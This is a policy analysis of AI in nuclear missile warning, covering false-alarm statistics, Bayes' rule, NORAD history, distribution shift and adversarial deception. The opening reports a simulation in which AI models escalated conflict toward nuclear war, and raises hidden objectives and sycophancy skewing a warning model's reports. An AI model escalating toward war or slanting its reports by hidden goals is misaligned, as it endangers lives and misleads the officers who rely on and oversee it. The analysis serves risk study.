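Saltini's example of misalignment is a simulation in which five AI models tended to escalate a conflict. One of them justified a move towards nuclear war with the words "I just want to have peace in the world". Unlike those models, a warning model would only report and not choose actions, but a hidden objective (a goal acquired in training that ordinary tests do not show) could still affect which evidence it reported and how strongly. The worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, comes more from research on chatbots than from writing about nuclear policy. VRYAN's human-written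 intelligence reports had the same fault.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) came out of a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Several participants called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks, unexpectedly poor at others, and sensitive to context. Testers normally hope that success on sample cases will carry over to similar ones, but a spiky model may fail on a case that looks easy to them. Participants therefore wanted to test the people and the model together, with engineers and operators closely involved.

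The participants also warned that faster systems can make institutions more brittle if they leave less time for judgment, communication and correction. If they are right, a warning centre could become more brittle even as its model became less so. The federation wants officials to prevent "function creep", in which a tool adopted for support work gradually takes on riskier functions without new tests. Better models probably increase this danger because they can do riskier tasks, such as writing an attack assessment, that a filter for infrared data cannot.

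Austin Long, a former strategic stability official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, disagreed in a paper circulated before the meeting. He wrote that AI could speed up the assessment by comparing new signals with past launches and by quickly adding intelligence on an adversary's nuclear readiness or patrol patterns. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. Long is right to compare the two, but he gives no error rate for either. His case is stronger for recognising a launch than for judging intentions.

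### Fewer errors, more risk

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, write that the current limitations of AI may eventually disappear while new and unpredictable risks emerge. This claim is hard to refute because it is true of almost any technology. They are more specific about "insidious errors" that can pass undetected through a complex system even when humans are involved, and they propose a way to calculate the danger.

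Their method is the event tree, which engineers use to assess nuclear power plants. It starts with a fault and follows it through each safeguard, multiplying the chances that the safeguards fail. In their example, a model hallucinates data about a threat. Other systems may correct the data automatically, or operators may check the original source. If both safeguards fail, people prepare recommendations for a strike based on the false threat. They suggest one in 10 million per year as a possible ceiling for the risk of an accidental launch from all causes.

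A hypothetical example shows why fewer errors might not mean less risk. Suppose an older model falsely reports a threat once a year. The other systems miss one such error in a thousand, operators miss one in a hundred of those that remain, and leaders act on one in a hundred of those that reach them. The risk of an accidental launch is one in 10 million per year, exactly the ceiling. A better model falsely reports a threat only once in ten years, but its errors are so plausible that operators miss half of those that reach them. The risk is now one in 2 million per year, five times higher, although the model makes a tenth as many errors. A better model might also show operators the source data, so that they miss fewer errors than before. Experiments with officers could show which effect is larger, at least for the errors that experimenters think to include.

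Critics who think the objections persist would oppose calculating the risk at all, because nobody knows how often people or software would fail in a real nuclear crisis. Saltini and Pan concede that countries may be unable to measure the risk with any confidence, but think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

The two views also differ on what to expect as models improve. If the limits lie in the problem, waiting for better models gains little. A government should use AI where good records exist and keep it away from attack assessment, and that advice would be much the same in ten years. If failures change form, better models may be worse for a time, until crews learn how they fail. Horowitz gives a reason to expect such a period. He writes that technologies that improve slowly and steadily tend to escape the cycle of hype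 and disappointment, and AI has not improved slowly. In his research with Lauren Kahn, people with a little knowledge of AI were prone to overconfidence in it. He also expects very slow progress to be fairly safe, because militaries would judge the systems unready and not use them.

The Pentagon is partly waiting for now, though Scharre and Depp reported that some work continued, such as on NC3 cybersecurity. On the view that the objections change form, the delay is useful if the military spends it learning how capable models mislead people. On the view that they persist, more time would teach little about the cases that matter most.

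Few of these writers state formal predictions, but their arguments imply different results as models become more capable:

| Original objection | Capability removes it | The limit persists | The failure changes form |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real attacks to train on | General knowledge lets models judge unprecedented cases nearly as well as familiar ones. | Models improve on recorded launches, but nobody can show that they would recognise an attack. | Models give plausible answers about unprecedented cases, and gaps in their knowledge become harder to notice. |
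| Adversaries can fool the systems | Models compare sources and catch most deceptions. | Attackers improve too, and determined ones keep succeeding. | Crude tricks stop working, and attackers turn to planted reports and tampering with the model. |
| The systems fail on unfamiliar inputs | The loss of accuracy shrinks with each generation of models. | Accuracy still drops sharply when conditions differ from the training data. | Failures become rarer but harder to predict, and more convincing when they happen. |
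| Nobody can see why they decide as they do | Models give reasons that officers can check and rely on. | Nobody can trace an answer to its causes, whatever reasons the model gives. | Explanations become more fluent, and officers catch a smaller share of the errors. |

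## Rare events: detecting an attack that has never happened

Most writers treat the lack of real attacks as a training problem. Rarity would cause another problem even for a model that had learned to recognise an attack almost perfectly, because most reports of a very rare event are false. How many are false depends partly on the sensors and partly on how likely the event was in the first place, which no satellite or radar can measure.

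### What one alarm is worth

Take a warning system that either raises an alarm on a given day or stays silent. Let p be the chance of an attack that day, d the chance that the system detects an attack if there is one, and f the chance that it raises an alarm on a day without an attack. A true alarm needs an attack and a detection, so its chance is p × d. A false alarm needs a quiet day and an error, so its chance is (1 − p) × f. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the probability that an alarm is real:

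(p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' rule. Statisticians call p the prior, or base rate, because it describes how likely an attack was before the alarm went off.

Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 per day, and the system detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm per 1,000 days. Over ten million days (about 27,000 years), there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. When an officer hears an alarm, the chance that it is real is therefore about 1%.

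Better detection hardly changes this, because a perfect detector would add only one true alarm to the 99. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the system could raise a false alarm only about once in 277 years, and nobody could confirm that rate by watching the system run.

An alarm with a 1% chance of being real is not a good reason to launch missiles, but it is still worth having if it prompts a response that does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as starting bomber engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators to the Armed Services Committee, describes such a response. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip put non-existent Soviet missiles on the screens at Strategic Air Command. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start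 the engines, and the crews shut them down shortly afterwards.

### The same alarm in a crisis

Now suppose that the two countries are in a severe crisis and that the chance of an attack has risen to 1 in 100 per day. The sensors are the same and so is the alarm, but it is now about 91% likely to be real. With detection held at 99%, the probability that an alarm is real comes out as follows:

| Chance of attack that day | One false alarm per 1,000 days | One per 10,000 days | One per 100,000 days |
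|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

Cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold raises the probability that an alarm on an ordinary day is real from 1% to 50%. A crisis can raise it above 50% with no change to the equipment. This can be dangerous even if false alarms are no more common in a crisis. At one false alarm per 1,000 days, the chance of one during a month-long crisis is only about 3%, but officers who believed that alarm would be reasoning correctly from what they knew.

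Nobody has a record from which to estimate the prior probability of an attack during a crisis. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American forces spent 30 days on heightened alert. If the chance of an attack had been 1 in 100 on each of those days, the chance of getting through all 30 without one would have been 74%. At 1 in 1,000, it would have been 97%. The peaceful outcome is consistent with either assumption, but in the example an alarm is 91% likely to be real under the first and only 50% under the second.

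American procedures once included something close to a prior. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair on how the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, combined its evidence. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and had high confidence in an attack if any two gave positive signs. If intelligence already pointed to war, a false alarm from one sensor could therefore be enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack, because it worried the cause might be sabotage.

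Such rules make sense to a commander who fears missing an attack, but they raise the false-alarm rate when the prior probability of attack is highest. Suppose the looser rules produced a false alarm every 50 days instead of every 1,000. On a day with a 1-in-100 chance of attack, an alarm would then be real only about a third of the time, and an officer who still gave it a 91% chance of being real would be far too confident.

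### Why accuracy misleads

In this example, a system that never warns of an attack is right on 99.999% of days. The system that detects 99% of attacks is right on only about 99.9% of days because of its false alarms, so it makes about a hundred times as many mistakes. Accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them, because it favors the system that detects no attacks.

A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a claim that a warning model is "99.9% accurate". The buyer needs to know the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and the conditions under which the developers measured each.

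### Counting false alarms

The false-alarm rate in the example was assumed. Real American figures are public for only a few years because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. The best source, Marsh's (1985) master's thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, gives NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983.

NORAD counted the conference calls at which officers assessed warnings. Duty officers examined a signal in a missile display conference. If the signal looked threatening, more senior people joined them for a threat assessment conference. The United States is not known to have ever reached the next stage, a missile attack conference with the president.

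Over the seven years, Marsh's figures add up to 17,796 routine display conferences, 999 display conferences about possible threats, and six threat assessment conferences. Depending on which of these counts as an alarm, the system raised about seven a day, one every two or three days, or one every 14 months. A total of 20,784 "false indications" of attack that has circulated for 1977 to 1984 appears to consist mostly of routine conferences. Hart and Goldwater say the routine conferences dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, including changes in the position or settings of the sensors.

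The number of display conferences about possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh offers explanations other than a worsening system: more sensitive sensors had come into service, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had revised the criteria for calling a conference.

Even the six serious cases had different kinds of causes. Hart and Goldwater describe the four from 1979 and 1980. Two began with real objects, an old rocket body falling out of orbit and a salvo of Soviet missiles fired from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The other two, the training tape of November 1979 and the faulty chip of June 1980, came from inside the American computer system. During the chip failure, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference largely to end the confusion and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The count therefore depends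 on officers' decisions as well as machine errors.

### From false alarms to accidental war

Several researchers have used these counts to estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war, with widely differing results. Marsh treated the six threat assessments as about one serious false alarm a year. She calculated that if the United States launched on evidence from one type of sensor, and the president chose to retaliate, the expected wait for an accidental war would be at least one year. Requiring two types of sensor would raise that minimum to 19,467 years. The second figure is based on the chance of another false alarm within 27 minutes of the first, and it assumes that the two are independent.

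Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded in *Accidental Nuclear War* that under a policy of launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50% of the time during a lengthy crisis. Barrett and colleagues note that this leaves open how often such crises happen. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that retaliation follows automatically if officers cannot resolve the alarm in time.

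The time limit still matters. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time needed. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y. Its most likely values for the time American leaders would have to decide under launch on warning are about 20 minutes for a land-based missile and a little over three minutes for a submarine's missile. On those figures, about one false alarm in 330 would outlast the decision time for a land-based missile, compared with two in five for a submarine's. A month-long crisis at the 1983 rate would bring about 21 conferences. If only two of them concerned submarines, the chance that at least one ran past the deadline would be over 60%.

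Barrett and colleagues built the most complete of the public models, covering crises and calm periods in both the United States and Russia. They took false alarm rates from the NORAD record, allowed for a terrorist nuclear explosion being mistaken for an attack, and ran 10,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. The average estimate was a 2% chance per year that one country would launch in response to a false warning. The median was 0.9%, and the middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false warning only in a crisis, the average fell to 1%.

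The width of that range is probably more informative than its centre. Barrett and colleagues had only one case from which to estimate how likely a leader is to launch after a mistaken missile attack conference in calm times. In 1995, a Norwegian research rocket led Russia's leaders to consider retaliating, but they did not launch. Starting from complete ignorance and adding this one case of restraint gives an average launch probability of one in three. For crises, with no cases, the average is one in two. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. They think some of their probabilities are too high, but also that the model leaves out many ways things could go wrong.

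History offers only a loose check. From 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war, Barrett and colleagues calculated that an annual probability above 8% could be rejected with 95% confidence, but few people believe the probability is that high. Their median is close to Martin Hellman's estimate that deterrence fails, from all causes, at a rate of about 1% a year. This agreement is weak support because they took their crisis probabilities from his work.

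Hellman's figure of one per cent a year is also a rough check on the prior in the worked example. It equals about 1 in 36,500 per day, and with that prior the alarm would be real about 2.6% of the time instead of 1%. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman favours the same kind of method as Saltini and Pan, but he acknowledges that it is hard to transfer from nuclear power and spaceflight to deterrence. RAND researchers found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

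### What a better model can improve

More capable models help most clearly by reducing false alarms. Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more attacks. Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem for the infrared satellites, which have to distinguish missiles from natural phenomena with similar signatures. A better model can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks because it separates the two kinds of signal more accurately. Comparing new signals with the signatures of known missiles, one of the uses Agahi describes, would help.

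It would help less with the salvo from the Kuril Islands, because those really were missiles. To lower the false-alarm rate in such cases, a system has to distinguish an exercise from an attack, usually by the predicted point of impact or by intelligence. Some of the gains don't require AI. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that under most conditions he should compare data directly from the sensors with NORAD's data before alerting the bombers.

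Fewer false alarms may not reduce the risk of war in proportion. Barrett and colleagues found this when they lowered the rates in their model, though mainly because of how they estimated the chance that a threat assessment would lead to a missile attack conference. With fewer threat assessments on record, they had less evidence that officers normally stop at that stage. This is partly a statistical artefact, but crews might face a similar difficulty. Officers learn what false alarms look like by seeing them, so one who has never seen any has good reason, under Bayes' rule, to take the first seriously.

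Speed could matter as much as accuracy. In the calculation above, cutting the average time to resolve an alarm from 3.5 minutes to one would reduce the share of submarine alarms that outlast the decision time from 40% to 4%. A model that quickly found the faulty component or the announced space launch could do this without estimating the prior. Faster resolution would not help when there is no time to decide, and Barrett and colleagues put the most likely decision time at effectively zero for a missile fired from a submarine close to Russia.

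### Training on simulated attacks

A developer who wants to teach a model what an attack looks like has to simulate one. Simulation can produce as many examples as needed, but somebody has to decide how many missiles the enemy fires, from where, in what order and with what decoys. The model learns those assumptions along with the physics. Missile tests can be used to check the simulated physics, but no comparable data exist to check the assumed attack plan.

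Human officers also learn from invented scenarios. In June 1980 the command posts rejected the false data partly because the display did not follow the logical sequence they expected from a missile launch. They were right, but Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. A model trained on orderly simulated attacks would have this weakness too. Greater capability might worsen it if the model learned the simulated pattern more exactly, or reduce it if the model could reason about how an enemy would depart from that pattern.

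Simulation also distorts the prior. If the training data had the same proportion of attacks as the real world, a classifier trained for accuracy would learn never to report an attack. Engineers therefore train it on far more attacks than it would ever encounter. Suppose half of the training examples are attacks, and a particular signal is 990 times as likely in an attack as on a quiet day, as in the worked example. A well-trained classifier would report 99.9% confidence that the signal is an attack, when the correct figure on an ordinary day is 1%.

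Engineers can use Bayes' rule to correct a model's confidence score for the rarity of real attacks, provided they know the prior. An officer who sees the score on a screen cannot tell whether they have done so. The correction is harder with a general-purpose model, because no one chose the proportion of attacks in its training data. That data includes histories, exercises and novels in which nuclear attacks are much more common than in reality, and the effect on the model's assessment of a real alarm is hard to predict.

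### Asking a model for the prior

A general-purpose model could also estimate the prior probability of an attack from diplomatic traffic and troop movements. The estimate might calm a crisis. If officers feared that the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 100, and a reliable model estimated it at nearer 1 in 1,000, the probability that the same alarm was real would fall from 91% to 50%.

It is hard to know whether the model is reliable, because researchers can measure the forecasting skill that Pruet and colleagues report only on questions whose answers become known. Forecasters usually score predictions by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. On that measure, a model that puts the daily chance of attack at 1 in 100,000 and one that puts it at 1 in a million get nearly identical scores on every day without an attack. Sixty years without an attack would not settle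 which is right either, since the first model would have given that outcome a probability of about 80% and the second about 98%. Yet an alarm on an ordinary day is ten times as credible on the first model's figure as on the second's.

Double counting is a further danger. Suppose a report that the other side is dispersing its bombers makes an attack ten times as likely. An alarm that would have a 1% chance of being real on an ordinary day should then have about a 9% chance. Now suppose the warning model's assessment already includes the report, but the officers take it as a pure sensor reading. They adjust for the bombers again and arrive at about 50%. NORAD's old practice of counting strategic intelligence as equal to a sensor at least made it obvious where the intelligence entered the calculation, whereas a fluent summary that combines everything may not.

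Designers could reduce this risk by requiring two separate outputs. One would measure the strength of the sensor evidence, or how much more likely the signal is during an attack than otherwise. The other would give the political estimate and list the reports behind it. Engineers could test the first against thousands of recorded signals. Officers could compare the second with their own reading of the crisis, although they would have no better record to check it against than the model has.

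## New weapons and damaged sensors: performance outside the training data

Recorded signals come from particular missiles and sensors at a particular time. A model that scores well on them may do much worse if the missile is new, if some sensors are damaged or replaced, or if a war is producing many other launches. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Critics were referring to this problem when they warned that machine learning fails on unfamiliar inputs. A serious crisis could bring all three changes at once.

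### Weapons that ballistic warning was not built for

Once a ballistic missile's motor stops, gravity determines most of the remaining path. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes these trajectories as easy to predict. Officers rely on this predictability to estimate the point of impact.

A hypersonic glide vehicle starts on a rocket, as a ballistic warhead does, but then glides through the upper atmosphere and can turn on the way. Infrared satellites should still see the launch, but the intended target is harder to predict, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. Most ground radars also detect the vehicle only late in its flight, because it flies low and the curve of the Earth hides it, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Report to Congress Hypersonic Missile Defense*. A radar at sea level can see a ballistic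 warhead 1,200 km up from roughly 3,600 km away, but a glide vehicle 50 km up only from about 800 km. At five kilometres a second, the vehicle would cover that distance in under three minutes.

In *On the Horizon*, a collection of papers by young nuclear specialists, Ahmed, Badu and colleagues (2025) repeat a claim that Russia's newest intercontinental weapons could reach the United States in about 15 minutes, half the usual time. The claim seems doubtful for a glide vehicle, since ordinary intercontinental warheads already travel at hypersonic speed. Officers would lose warning time mostly because radar would confirm the attack later.

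A fractional orbital system puts its warhead into low orbit and brakes it before it completes one orbit. It can approach from any direction, including the south, where warning coverage is thin. Until the braking rocket fires, the track looks much like a satellite launch and does not show the target. A model would misapply its general knowledge here if it dismissed the alarm because the other country had announced a space launch that morning.

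Russia's Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. Ahmed and colleagues write that it may be able to loiter, unlike Soviet-era weapons. A satellite might detect the booster that launches it, but after that the missile has no rocket plume and can fly low enough to avoid distant radars. A ballistic missile's launch fixes its arrival time to within a few minutes, but a Burevestnik could arrive many hours after launch. Officers would have to keep watching for a weapon that their sensors had probably lost.

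Russia's Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, raises a different problem because neither infrared satellites nor warning radars measure what is inside a warhead. Russia fired one at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 21 November 2024. In an explainer carried by Gulf Times after the strike, the analyst William Alberque said that American satellites can detect any ballistic missile launch within seconds. But Ahmed and colleagues fear that, in a war between NATO and Russia, Washington might assume the warheads were nuclear. A better model could not determine the warhead type from these sensor data. It could only estimate the odds from Russia's past behaviour and the state of the war, which is a political judgment.

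Missile signals may change even where the physics stays the same. Before the last SBIRS satellite was launched, Colonel Brian Denaro, a Space Force official, said that new missiles were "dimmer" and "faster burning", according to CBS News' *Space Force early warning satellite launched into orbit*. A classifier trained on older, brighter plumes would tend to miss them.

### Damaged radars and replaced satellites

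In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning sites. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir, in southern Russia. Images of the other site, at Orsk near Kazakhstan, showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar. The Armavir radars have a range of about 6,000 km, according to RFE/RL, and face the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf. A Ukrainian intelligence source said the sites monitored Ukrainian forces, but the nuclear policy expert James Acton calculated that they could have contributed little to the war. American officials told Ukraine they were concerned that Russia might think someone was trying to weaken its nuclear warning.

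Iran damaged a comparable radar on 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with the United States and Israel. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reports that satellite images showed damage to at least one of the three faces of an American-made AN/FPS-132 in Qatar. Radars of the same family provide nuclear warning from Greenland and northern England. Iran said it had used a missile, but Ynet reported that a drone was more likely. Ground photographs that appeared in April suggested heavier damage than the satellite images did, though The Aviationist (2026) cautioned that they did not show its full extent.

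Another Iranian attack apparently destroyed an AN/TPY-2, a smaller missile-defence radar, in Jordan. Losing such a radar leaves a defender "partially blinded", Alberque told ABC News (2026). TWZ notes that fewer radars also mean fewer ways to check whether a track is false. It could not confirm claims that the damage had delayed missile alerts. None of the strikes hit the radars that guard the United States itself.

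A radar that loses one face may be harder for software to handle than one that fails completely, because a complete failure is obvious. The damaged radar may keep sending data that look normal but have a blind sector or more noise than before, and a model trained on data from the intact radar would treat an empty patch of sky as evidence that nothing was there.

Jamming can have a similar effect. *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) quotes General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, describing "persistent satellite communication and GPS jamming" in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. He was talking about communications and navigation rather than warning sensors, but warning data travel over communication links, so jamming could make tracks arrive late or with gaps. GAO adds that the main American warning satellites are few and sit in predictable positions, which makes them tempting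 targets, and that China is developing directed-energy and electronic weapons to use against satellites.

The United States is also changing its sensors by choice. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which began in 1970. GAO describes plans for at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, with contracts for a new batch every two years and a working life of about five years for each satellite. These satellites could detect a glide vehicle from the heat it generates as it moves through the air, which would fill the worst gap in the present system. But each one watches a given area for only about ten minutes, and the satellite's speed makes it harder to separate a missile from the background. A model trained on SBIRS recordings would have to learn to work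 with these data, and then with data from the next batch. Engineers can prepare for this by collecting data from a new satellite before anyone relies on it, but they can't do the same for a radar that a drone has just hit.

### A background full of launches

Even when the missiles are familiar and the sensors work, a war changes what normal activity looks like. The American military tracked more than 11,000 missile launches after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Aviation Week's *Spacecom*. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, July 2025) reported that American warning crews had tracked thousands of launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. Many of those events are not missiles. SBIRS also detects explosions, fires and plane crashes, and CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* puts the number of non-missile events at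 thousands a year.

More launches give a model more chances to raise a false alarm. If a model mistook one unrelated launch in 10,000 for an attack on the United States, it would raise about one false alarm every 27 years at one launch a day, and about one a year at 30 launches a day, even though the model had become no worse. A daily false-alarm rate therefore holds only for the launch rate at which engineers measured it.

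War also provides examples that peacetime tests cannot, such as large salvos, missiles that fail, and launches under cover of other fighting. A model that learns from them should recognise a rocket in a cluttered scene more reliably. But most of these missiles were never aimed at the United States, so the model would also learn to treat a salvo from a country at war as no threat to the United States, which is almost always correct but would be wrong in an actual attack.

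The agreement between different kinds of sensor can change too. In Iran's October 2024 attack on Israel, the United States and Iran both counted 200 missiles, while Israel counted 180. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* infers that 20 missiles failed soon after launch, so American satellites detected them but they never rose into view of Israel's radars. If that is right, one real launch in ten had no radar confirmation. A model trained to treat a satellite detection without a radar track as a glitch would have dismissed all 20. That would have been harmless here, but the same rule would be unreliable in a war in which the enemy is also destroying radars.

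### Measuring robustness

Researchers in computer vision have a way to tell whether better models cope with unfamiliar data. They test many models on ordinary images and again on a shifted set, such as familiar objects photographed from odd angles. Accuracy usually falls on the shifted set, but models that do better on the ordinary test also tend to do better on the shifted one. On a suitably scaled graph, the results lie close to a line, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that expectation:

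effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted by the line

If models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually score 60% on the shifted set, a new model that scores 80% on ordinary data and 70% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of ten percentage points. A model with no effective robustness can still improve on earlier ones, because models with higher ordinary accuracy usually score higher on the shifted set too. But it will do worse on the shifted set than on ordinary data, by about as much as its ordinary score predicts.

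The early results favoured the pessimists. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Techniques that protected models against artificial changes, such as added noise, gave little protection against natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but even that fell far short of closing the gap in accuracy between ordinary and naturally shifted images. A model's accuracy on ordinary images largely predicted its accuracy on shifted ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found the same relationship in many other tests, including one on satellite photographs, though it was much weaker in some cases, such as tissue slides from different hospitals.

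*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP did much better on unfamiliar images than its score on the standard test would have predicted. It matched an older classifier on that test, at 76.2%, but scored 72.3% on household objects in unusual positions, where the older classifier fell to 32.6%. This is the best early evidence for the optimists' claim that general knowledge can replace task-specific examples.

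The same paper also contains the best reasons for caution. When the researchers adapted CLIP to the standard test, its score there rose by about nine points, but its average on the shifted sets fell slightly. A warning centre that fine-tuned a general-purpose model on its own recordings might lose robustness in the same way. CLIP was also weak at classifying satellite images, and it did worse than a very simple program on handwritten digits because its training data contained almost no similar images. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP had mostly got around brittleness because its training data were so varied that few inputs were unfamiliar. Most missile-warning data are classified, so training data from the internet would include very few of them.

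Later tests on Earth observation, the closest public counterpart to missile warning, suggest the same. *GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2025) compared models across 19 datasets and found that none was best overall. Models trained on ordinary photographs did best on sharp, high-resolution images, while models built for satellite data did better on tasks that needed several bands of light, many of them invisible to the eye. General training therefore transferred less well to data that didn't resemble photographs, and infrared observation of a glide vehicle from orbit produces data of that kind. No comparable public test of a general-purpose model on missile-warning tracks seems to exist, and DIU wrote in its call for bids that existing tools struggle to track emerging threats.

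### What ARC-AGI-3 adds

Models have improved fastest on unfamiliar problems that call for reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of machine reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test places a model in small, game-like environments without telling it the rules, so it must work out what to do by acting and observing the results. People can solve all the environments. The foundation reported that the best score by a leading model at the test's release was 0.50%. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

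These results are strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat what they have seen. Lin's argument that machine learning merely reorganises its data may still be true in some sense, but it gave no reason to expect a jump from under 1% to over 60% in six months on environments built to be new. Critics who expect models to fail whenever the rules change now need to specify which kinds of change they mean.

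ARC-AGI-3 is much less informative about radar and infrared data. Its environments give clean observations, so the difficulty lies in working out the rules, whereas much of the difficulty in warning comes from observations that may be faint, late or wrong. A model in the test can also experiment, but a warning officer cannot repeat a launch to check an interpretation. Scores differed greatly between the two harnesses, so a score reflects both the model and the software around it. A warning centre would need its own harness to supply the model with information on which radars are working, and the quality of that information could matter as much as the choice of model.

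DIU asks bidders for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects in "degraded data environments". The request is reasonable, but data from damaged sensors often justify less confidence. Software that meets the requirement by overstating its confidence would be worse than software that reports low confidence when the data are poor.

### A glide vehicle and a damaged radar

Suppose a frontier model was trained on everything published about glide vehicles but never on the track of one. Satellite data indicate a launch, and officers put the chance that it is a real attack at 50%. They wait for data from the radar network, part of which an enemy damaged earlier in the war, and no track appears.

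The significance of the missing track depends on the probability, m, that the radars would miss a real weapon at that point in its flight. If a false alarm never produces a radar track, then by Bayes' rule the missing track lowers the probability of a real attack from 50% to m ÷ (1 + m). The values of m below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Chance that radar misses a real weapon | Chance that the attack is real |
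|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, intact radars | 5% | 5% |
| Ballistic missile, damaged radars | 30% | 23% |
| Glide vehicle still below the horizon | 100% | 50% |
| Glide vehicle above the horizon, damaged radars | between 10% and 70% | between 9% and 41% |

A narrow classifier trained on ballistic missiles and intact radars would in effect use the first row every time, and would report to officers that the alarm was almost certainly false. The general-purpose model could do much better. It can use the fact that a glide vehicle flies low to calculate when a radar should first detect one, and recognise that an empty screen before then is not evidence of a false alarm. That raises the estimate from 5% to 50% without requiring any example of a glide vehicle's track. The model could also work out which targets the vehicle could still reach.

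A model cannot get the numbers in the last row by reading, because they depend on how well this particular damaged radar detects this particular vehicle, and nobody has measured that. Engineers could check the radar against satellites whose orbits they know, which would reveal a blind sector. But a satellite hundreds of kilometres up is a poor test of how well the radar detects a vehicle 50 km up, surrounded by hot gas. The model also cannot recover data that the sensors have already discarded. According to GAO, a processor on each satellite in the planned low-orbit system picks out possible missiles, reduces them to a position, a motion and a brightness, and sends a standard message to the ground. If that processor rejects a faint glide vehicle as clutter, the model receives no data about it.

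In the last row, the model should report the range and explain why it is so wide. It could also help to narrow the range. Some of the planned satellites carry sensors with a smaller field of view that can be pointed, and a model that predicted where a glide vehicle should be could direct them there. If they found nothing where a real vehicle would have been visible, officers would have much better grounds for calling the alarm false. This depends on having working satellites in the right place, and GAO warns that the Space Development Agency, which is building them, may not deliver the system as quickly as planned.

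## Deliberate deception of warning systems

An opponent may also send a warning system unfamiliar data to make it fail. Suppose a model misjudges one input in a million and receives a thousand inputs a day. If the inputs arrive by chance, the model will make an error about once in three years. An opponent who can find and send an input that the model misjudges can cause the error on a chosen day. The model's average accuracy is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how well the model will do against an opponent.

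*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared random and adversarial interference in small games, mostly simplified poker. The researchers trained programs to play, then removed some of their moves, either at random or by an adversary's choice. The adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 possible situations, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531. These are toy games, but the trend makes sense, because a more complex game has more weak points for an adversary to choose from.

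### Who would want what

A state planning a first strike wants the other side to miss the attack, notice it late or mistake it for something else. A few minutes of doubt may be enough, particularly if the missiles come from submarines. A third party might instead want to cause a false alarm that draws two rivals into war. Russia and China have strong reasons not to fake an attack of their own on the United States, because they would suffer the retaliation. Those with the most to gain from a false alarm, such as a smaller state or a terrorist group, probably know much less about American sensors.

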